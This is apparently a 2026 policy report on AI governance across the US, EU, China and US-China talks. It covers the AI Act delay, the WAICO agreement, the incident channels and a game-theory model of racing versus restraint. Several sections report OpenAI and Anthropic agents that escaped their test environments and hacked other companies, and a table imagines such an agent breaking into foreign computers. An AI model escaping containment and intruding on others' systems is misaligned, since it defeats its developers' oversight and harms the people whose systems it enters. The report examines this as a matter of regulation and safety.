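The Trump administration has pressed the EU over its technology rules since Vance's speech in Paris. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August, a month after a US-EU trade deal, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that the EU should change its digital rules if it wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

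Days before Lutnick's visit, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, scoring loan applications and marking exams. According to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The first date is 16 months later than planned, and the second is a year later. The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

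The timing gives some support to the idea that American pressure caused the delay. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson flatly ruled out a pause. Trump then threatened tariffs, and by November the Commission was proposing a pause. The Commission would have been unlikely to admit a connection even if there had been one.

The idea that Washington dictated the Omnibus is harder to reconcile with what the law contains. American AI companies most disliked the rules for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus kept the main duties in those rules. The AI Office received its powers over those companies on schedule, six days after the amendment took effect. The duties that the EU postponed fall on many European banks, hospitals, employers and manufacturers, as well as on American software suppliers.

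European companies and politicians had also called for a delay themselves. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister had asked for a pause in June, and in September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped EU policy, said the stage covering high-risk systems should wait. The European Commission's stated reason for the delay was the problems that businesses and others had raised in consultations during 2025. This explanation is plausible because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

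European demands and missing standards would probably have caused some delay even without Trump, and European industry wanted more than it got. Trump's threats probably made it harder for anyone in Brussels to argue against a delay.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first hard case under the new powers concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped and hacked other companies in the summer of 2026. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the Act. This was a small success for the reporting duty, because an American company told a foreign regulator about a failure in its own laboratory.

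In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests to makers of the most advanced models, asking how they prevent theft of their models by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The Commission's scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, these covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. By late November the Commission was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

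Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that a separate article of the Act also excludes such research from its scope. Some lawyers argue that both incidents happened during testing and therefore fall outside the law.

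The Commission can point to Article 55, which tells makers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from their "development". That word would have little purpose if the law ignored everything before release. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the better reading for a model that the company already sells or later releases, but it is much weaker for an experimental model that never reaches the European market. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were being tested, and it could differ between the two companies.

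If the lawyers are right, the law would begin to apply only after the most capable systems had spent months in internal use. That gap is serious because a model that can break out of a laboratory is dangerous before anyone buys it.

The Trump administration's response would probably depend on how the case ends. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could prompt the same threat, or lead the administration to press the companies to share less with the Commission. But the administration would have trouble calling the Commission's concern frivolous, since its own officials had put export controls on Anthropic's models. The Act also allows a case to close without a fine if the company proposes safeguards and the Commission makes them binding. That would give Trump much less to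 retaliate against, and might improve safety more than a fine would.

### What the G7 agreed at Evian

At their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and worked on a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Trump had used the same phrase two weeks earlier in his executive order on testing. Extending that kind of early access to allied governments and companies would meet a practical European need, but it would also leave the US government to decide who counts as trusted.

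At a closed lunch with Presidents Trump and Macron and about a dozen technology executives, Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Altman suggested an international forum for testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada backed the coalition, but the leaders made no binding commitments.

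The proposal had appeal for an administration that wants allies to build on American technology, and it might have brought the United States back into work on common standards. European governments had reason to be wary so soon after the export controls on Anthropic. According to Huxiu, Macron warned Trump and the executives that the US government's power to switch off AI overnight would hurt both European customers and the AI companies.

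Huxiu's account also suggests that the warning was justified. The administration later lifted the measures, but by then European companies had become more interested in Chinese open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware. Siemens, for example, put Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. The United States can trade access for cooperation on safety only if its partners believe the access will last.

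### The Council of Europe convention

The United States and the EU have both signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Israel signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Switzerland in March.

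Countries that join the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must set up ways to identify and reduce risks, make sure people know, where appropriate, when they are dealing with a machine, and give people a way to complain if an AI system has violated their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no computing thresholds and requires no tests for frontier models, so it would add little to what either side already does about biological weapons or loss of control.

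The treaty has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had pushed for that flexibility, which makes the treaty weakest on frontier AI, since private companies build nearly all of it.

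The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed it under the Biden administration. Trump objects to international AI rules, so he has little reason to seek ratification, but the EU and other signatories could bring the convention into force without the United States.

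### Overlap and conflict

The practical overlap is in technical work and company procedures, where the two sides often ask for similar things by different means:

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | CAISSI and the security agencies test models from developers that agree to take part | Makers of systemic-risk models must test them, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
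| Company safety frameworks | Companies promised them at Seoul; California requires them from large developers | The code of practice asks for them; companies that do not sign must show another adequate method |
| Incident reports | California requires them; Congress has passed no general federal duty | Makers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department has used export controls | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

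The United States and Europe agree most firmly on testing. The Commission's scientific panel is working on three areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. CAISI works on the first two, and the American action plan supports research on the third. A test that shows whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is equally useful to both sides, and scientists can improve it without settling who should have legal power over the developer.

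Company frameworks may be even more durable, because they do not need the two governments to cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its existing safety and security practices meet the EU code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A large developer would rather maintain one set of procedures than several. California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, strengthens that incentive by requiring large frontier developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents. Companies could still give Brussels better documents while following looser practices at home, so the overlap is only as reliable as the checks on what they do.

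Incident reporting is less developed. The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. For high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that it wanted its reporting to match the OECD's common framework wherever possible. The United States belongs to the OECD, so that framework could give both sides common terms for describing incidents. However, the AI Act's confidentiality rules for information from companies could delay the Commission in passing a warning to Washington, and similar forms will not help much in an emergency if the governments do not share their reports.

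The United States and Europe openly disagree about whether AI rules should be compulsory and who has jurisdiction. In September 2026 the White House hosted technology companies that signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police" AI development (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Many American executives had said much the same that month, so the Commission's position on pacing was closer to the companies' than to the US government's.

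European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections will help. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global agreement. Von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expects it to take time. If Congress created the kind of regulator that pending bills propose, the AI Office would have an American counterpart with legal powers, and the two could recognise each other's tests or share evidence. However, Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

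## What does China propose for global AI governance?

China wants governments to agree on AI rules through the United Nations, and it wants developing countries to have an equal say and more access to the technology. It set out this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries. Chinese officials speak firmly about keeping AI under human control, but they have backed this with few international obligations. China's binding rules for its companies deal mainly with political and other forbidden content.

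### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and it remains Chinese policy. The Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, reproduces the text. The initiative's central principle is to give equal weight to development and to *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese promise of *anquan* can therefore refer to a model that escapes human control, a data leak or a threat to Communist Party rule.

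In the initiative, China called for countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. With that complaint, China was targeting the United States, which had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before Xi spoke.

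China's action plan followed in July 2025, three days after the American one. The text published by the state news agency Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good". Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, industry, energy, technical standards and training. One point is mainly about safety, and in it China proposes common methods of risk assessment, sharing information about threats and a system for responding to emergencies. These proposals are sensible, and two of them correspond to shared testing and incident warning, but China set no deadlines for them and named nobody to carry them out.

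### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference that released the action plan. A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is nevertheless independent of the UN system.

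The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Ten others were African and 12 were Asian, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa were among them. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. None of the signatories named so far belongs to the G7, and China is the only one with leading frontier developers.

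WAICO is not yet fully established. Its agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026. According to Xinhua, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said three days later that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members and that work to set it up was continuing. The agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

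The fullest account of the agreement comes from Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, who went through it article by article. Members promise to widen access to AI, cooperate on its development and address its risks together. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions are to:

- match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it
- help members build skills and institutions
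- coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source development
- bring members' policies closer to the UN's work and cooperate with other organisations

Nothing on this list lets WAICO inspect a laboratory, demand test results or collect incident reports. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add a testing centre later. Magliveras thinks WAICO might also produce binding principles without a new treaty, but that is speculation, as WAICO has not yet adopted its rules of procedure.

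Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes the decisions with support from a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members must attend a meeting. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified, a meeting would need 26 members, and 18 votes could then carry a decision. With only three members, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation. Magliveras worries that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement, although wider ratification would solve the problem.

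Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into classes. The Council may also consider members' level of development. WAICO may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes, and it may earn revenue from its projects. These terms would allow China or Chinese companies to pay for much of WAICO's work. Whether they do will become clearer when the Council adopts financial rules and a budget.

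Any country can apply to join WAICO, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice. Joining also carries little political risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes China as building an alternative institutional structure, but Kazakhstan evidently saw no need to choose between the Chinese and American initiatives. It signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in June 2026 and to WAICO in July.

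### What the 2026 Shanghai conference added

China hosts the World AI Conference every July. In 2026 Xi Jinping opened it himself, and representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The organisers released one action plan on cooperation and development and another on AI ethics.

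Xi's most concrete promises were about access to AI. According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), over the next five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional and political groups, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. Xi also called for early-warning and emergency systems for AI and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", another criticism of American controls.

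China's strongest safety language is in the statement it issued as conference chair, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which Jiemian published in full. Four of its 15 points are about security. China said leading AI companies should develop frontier models "with prudence" and fit them with guardrails, because advances in them could threaten banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport. It said AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, records of what they do and warnings when something goes wrong. It also called for worldwide crisis mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI.

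The chair's statement is more specific than the 2023 initiative, and its passage on agents was timely, since American agents broke out of their developers' test environments that same summer. But a chair's statement is a weak commitment, because the host issues it and the other governments do not sign it. China also did not say which Chinese companies count as "leading" or who would check their guardrails.

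At a UN summit in Geneva that summer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. If this led to foreign testers examining Chinese models before release, it would do more for safety than anything in the WAICO agreement.

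### The wording APEC members accepted

China chaired APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in 2026. APEC works by consensus and the United States is a member, so APEC's texts contain only language that the United States would accept.

In South Korea in November 2025, APEC leaders adopted a five-year AI initiative that opens with AI's potential for innovation, productivity and growth. Members used it as the starting point for APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which they agreed at an AI forum China hosted in Chengdu in July 2026. Their first area for cooperation was to "promote the secure development and deployment of AI". They also encouraged AI development that "prioritizes security", and encouraged each other to share experience of responsible development and adoption.

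The word "secure" probably made agreement easier. The Trump administration avoids the phrase "AI safety" but talks readily about security, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both. But each government can read the sentence in its own way, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

Before APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, but he gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). The leaders also adopted a separate *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026). APEC has given China and the United States some useful shared vocabulary, but this is a long way from common rules.

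### Content rules at home

China's domestic rules are much stricter than anything it has proposed abroad. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, these requirements apply to most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

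A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 or more. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit is meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse everything about China.

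The political purpose is clear from the first group of risks, which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, as well as terrorism and violent or obscene material. The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone make a pathogen, hacking into a power grid or evading its developer's control, so a chatbot could get a perfect score and still be dangerous in all three ways.

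The system shows that China can make companies test models before release and can keep a product off the market until it passes. The Chinese government could require tests for severe risks by adding them to this existing process, without creating a new regulator, but it would also need to close two gaps. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they do not cover dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory. They also apply only to services for people in mainland China, which leaves out foreign users who download a Chinese model's weights.

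### Measures against catastrophic risk

China's work on severe risks is newer and mostly voluntary. In September 2025, its national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that humans lose control of AI. The framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

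In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments but don't include the most demanding one, which is to stop developing a model that remains too risky.

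China's counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no legal power to make a company hand over its model. Foreign institutes can talk to it, but to learn whether a new Chinese model is dangerous, they must still rely on the developer or on whichever Chinese laboratory has examined it.

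Some of those laboratories do serious work. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for severe risks. The researchers found that no model had crossed their red lines, but they could not rule out that most had reached the warning level for help with biological and chemical weapons. If the Chinese government cared only about appearances, it would have had little reason to let the laboratory publish these results.

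### Safety or influence?

One view of all this is that Beijing sincerely wants to cooperate on safety. The other is that it wants influence, access to technology and a flattering contrast with Washington. Speeches cannot settle the matter, because both would produce the same speeches. They lead to different predictions about what China does when safety is costly:

| Subject | If safety is the main aim | If influence is the main aim |
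|---|---|---|
| Testing | Regulators require tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control before release | Regulators test hard for political content and leave severe risks to voluntary codes |
| Disclosure | Labs publish risk limits, test results and serious incidents, even embarrassing ones | Labs publish mainly what attracts users, such as weights and benchmark scores |
| Open-weight models | Labs keep weights private when tests cannot rule out serious misuse | Labs keep releasing their best weights, because free models win users abroad |

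The evidence on testing mostly supports the second view, because the binding assessment covers content and the work on severe risks is voluntary. China's record on disclosure is only a little better. None of the frontier safety frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 was Chinese. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature*, but eight months after releasing the weights. Companies may give regulators more information than they publish, which would help protect Chinese users but would not help a foreign government decide whether a model is safe.

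China's release of open-weight models is the hardest evidence to interpret. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European research institute CEIAS, that China hopes to make its open-weight models the global default. Low prices and easy access would then erode American companies' market share. China endorsed open source again at the 2026 conference, adding only that countries should encourage it "in a responsible manner". Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier than comparable Western ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. This is worrying because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

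But Chinese companies have their own reasons to release weights. A developer behind the leaders can win users and outside help by giving its model away, although García Herrero points out that the developer then struggles to charge for it. Chinese regulators may also believe that models some months behind the American frontier are not yet dangerous enough to withhold. This is a reasonable defence of past releases, but it weakens as the gap narrows, and García Herrero thinks recent Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are already close to frontier quality.

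WAICO fits the view that China is seeking influence better than the view that it is seeking safety. Blablová sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it could give Beijing more partners, steady support for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, expects China to use it to make state control of information seem normal. WAICO will do less to help China get technology, since its members cannot supply the advanced chips that Washington restricts. China's campaign against export controls helps more with that.

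Blablová notes that abrupt American decisions, including those on foreign access to Anthropic's models, make China look like the steadier partner. China also offers help with building AI capacity, which many governments want. In consultations before the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to put such help first, while most others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues.

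Influence therefore seems to be the main aim of China's international programme, while its technical institutions show a real but secondary concern about severe risks. A government can fear losing control of AI and still use a new organisation to gain influence. Other governments can test the depth of this concern by asking China for concessions, such as sharing results from tests of unreleased models. The most convincing evidence would be a Chinese laboratory keeping its best model's weights private after the model failed a safety test, or a regulator ordering it to do so. The 2023 measures set no threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger such an order.

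## Can the United States and China cooperate on AI safety while they compete?

The United States and China can cooperate on AI safety while they compete, but so far they have agreed on little beyond talking. In 2026 their presidents met three times, created a government dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, though they have not said which incidents would count. Joint limits on dangerous AI development would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to believe that the other was complying.

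### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compared the meeting to "setting up the table" and found no concrete result in either government's account.

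President Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower but more useful agreement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. They did not agree on a way to verify it. Neither government was known to want a machine in charge of its nuclear arsenal, so neither gave up much by agreeing. Still, officials on either side can cite the agreement if a general proposes more automation.

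Official talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presents the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. China announced the AI agreement two days later, when a Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered a question at a daily briefing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed to talks between their governments but gave no date or agenda.

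### The September agreements

US and Chinese officials first discussed AI at meetings held for other purposes. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, during a G20 gathering in North Carolina, and both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had "limited" exchanges about AI at a G20 finance meeting.

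The first formal AI talks of Trump's presidency followed in New York, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats usually use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. The teams discussed AI as part of wider trade consultations, and Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

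Trump lowered expectations on the day of the summit. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and reports that he said China took the same position. Two days later, the two governments announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the incident channel.

Their announcements differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but China used only "AI". Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

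They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. That seems fair. The governments had agreed to build a channel but not on how to use it, which was more than they had achieved in Geneva.

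### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

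The Chinese government's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a military agreement. After the Lima meeting in 2024, by contrast, both governments published the promise about nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is best treated as one side's report of a conversation until China confirms it.

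Even if the report is accurate, neither side has explained how the promise will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by a machine is "involved". Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones, and a drone swarm defending a ship might fall under the first description but not the second.

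Some headlines also announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the best evidence for this shows only a shared opinion. In an NBC News interview, which Reuters reported and a Danish news agency summarised in B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi thought it would be positive to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When asked what a minimal level meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails.

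On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He then told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulating AI, as Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026) reported. These statements can be reconciled because Trump objects mainly to rules that many governments write together and that bind American companies, while a bargain with Xi would leave Trump in control of the terms.

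Trump may also be more flexible at home than his speech suggested. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), a digest of agency reports, says he would not veto AI safeguards from Congress if he found them reasonable. But he returned to Washington with little to show beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues, according to Ordoñez (2026) in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*.

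### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Treasury has taken the lead on the American side. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. Giving Bessent the job has advantages because he sees his Chinese counterparts often and has Trump's confidence. But AI is now on the same agenda as tariffs and farm exports, and a trade dispute could easily end the AI talks too. The Treasury also doesn't test AI models, so specialists from CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Chinese laboratories will have to join if the talks are to cover testing. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants.

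Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not offer to share the results of American tests or ask to examine Chinese models.

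It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month, and there appears to be no public report of a separate session by 5 December. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised, or officials may have met quietly; otherwise, the governments missed their first deadline.

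The incident channel has a more basic problem. Berkowitz noted that neither government had said what kind of incident would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. These are hard questions, because the events most worth reporting are often the ones a government would most like to hide:

| Event | Why the other government needs to know | Why a government might stay silent |
|---|---|---|
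| An AI agent escapes a company's test environment and breaks into foreign computers | It might mistake the accident for a state attack | The report would admit a failure and might reveal what an unreleased model can do |
| Criminals use a model to attack banks in both countries | Its own banks could block the same method | The evidence might expose how intelligence agencies found it |
| Someone steals the weights of a dangerous unreleased model | The thief could run the model anywhere, without safeguards | The other government might be the suspect, or might try to get a copy |
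| Tests show that an open-weight model can help make a pathogen | People in its territory may already be running the model | A detailed warning could tell others what to look for |

The first event resembles the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes of summer 2026. Suppose one of those agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers. A useful warning would include when the break-in began, whether the agent was still active, how to recognise it and whom to call. It would not need to include the model's weights or how the company had trained it. A list of a few such events, with a short standard form for each, would make the channel far more useful without revealing much.

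The US government would also have to find out about the incident in time. Without a general federal reporting duty, a warning to China might depend on a company choosing to tell the government.

### A two-state example

Game theory can help show why warning each other is easier than slowing down together. Suppose two states must each choose between restraint, which means delaying the most dangerous AI development until safeguards are ready, and racing. Each gets a payoff, in arbitrary units, that combines security, wealth and the risk of disaster:

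| A state's choice | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both show restraint. A state that races alone gets a result of 3, since it gains an advantage but faces more danger than it would under mutual restraint. A state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, 1.

What a state should do depends on what it expects. Let p be the probability that the other side restrains. The average payoffs are:

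- Restrain: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability that the other government shows restraint, restraint is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, or when p is at least 50%. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. Two governments that both want restraint can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

Now suppose that a lone racer would gain a decisive lead, worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is always one more than restraint yields. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

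Talks mainly change p, a government's estimate of the chance that the other side will show restraint. If the estimate is 40%, racing has a slightly higher expected payoff than restraint (2.4 against 2.2). If talks raise it to 60%, restraint has the higher expected payoff (2.8 against 2.6). But a government that planned to race would also promise restraint, so the other side should raise its estimate only when it sees an action that such a government would avoid.

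Exchanging tests can change what governments believe the payoffs are. If both governments saw good evidence that the most capable models escape control, leading alone would look less attractive, with a payoff of perhaps 3 instead of 5, and a race between them might look more dangerous. Tests could also have the opposite effect by showing that a model is safer or more useful than expected.

Verification reduces the reward for cheating. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to respond, after which both race and get a payoff of 2. The lone racer's average payoff then falls from 5 to 3.5, and the restrained side's rises from 1 to 1.5. Restraint again becomes worthwhile when a side sees a 50% chance that the other will also hold back. If the chance of detection were below one in three, secret racing would still have a higher average payoff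 than mutual restraint.

| Change to the example | New payoffs | Restraint pays if the other side is at least this likely to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
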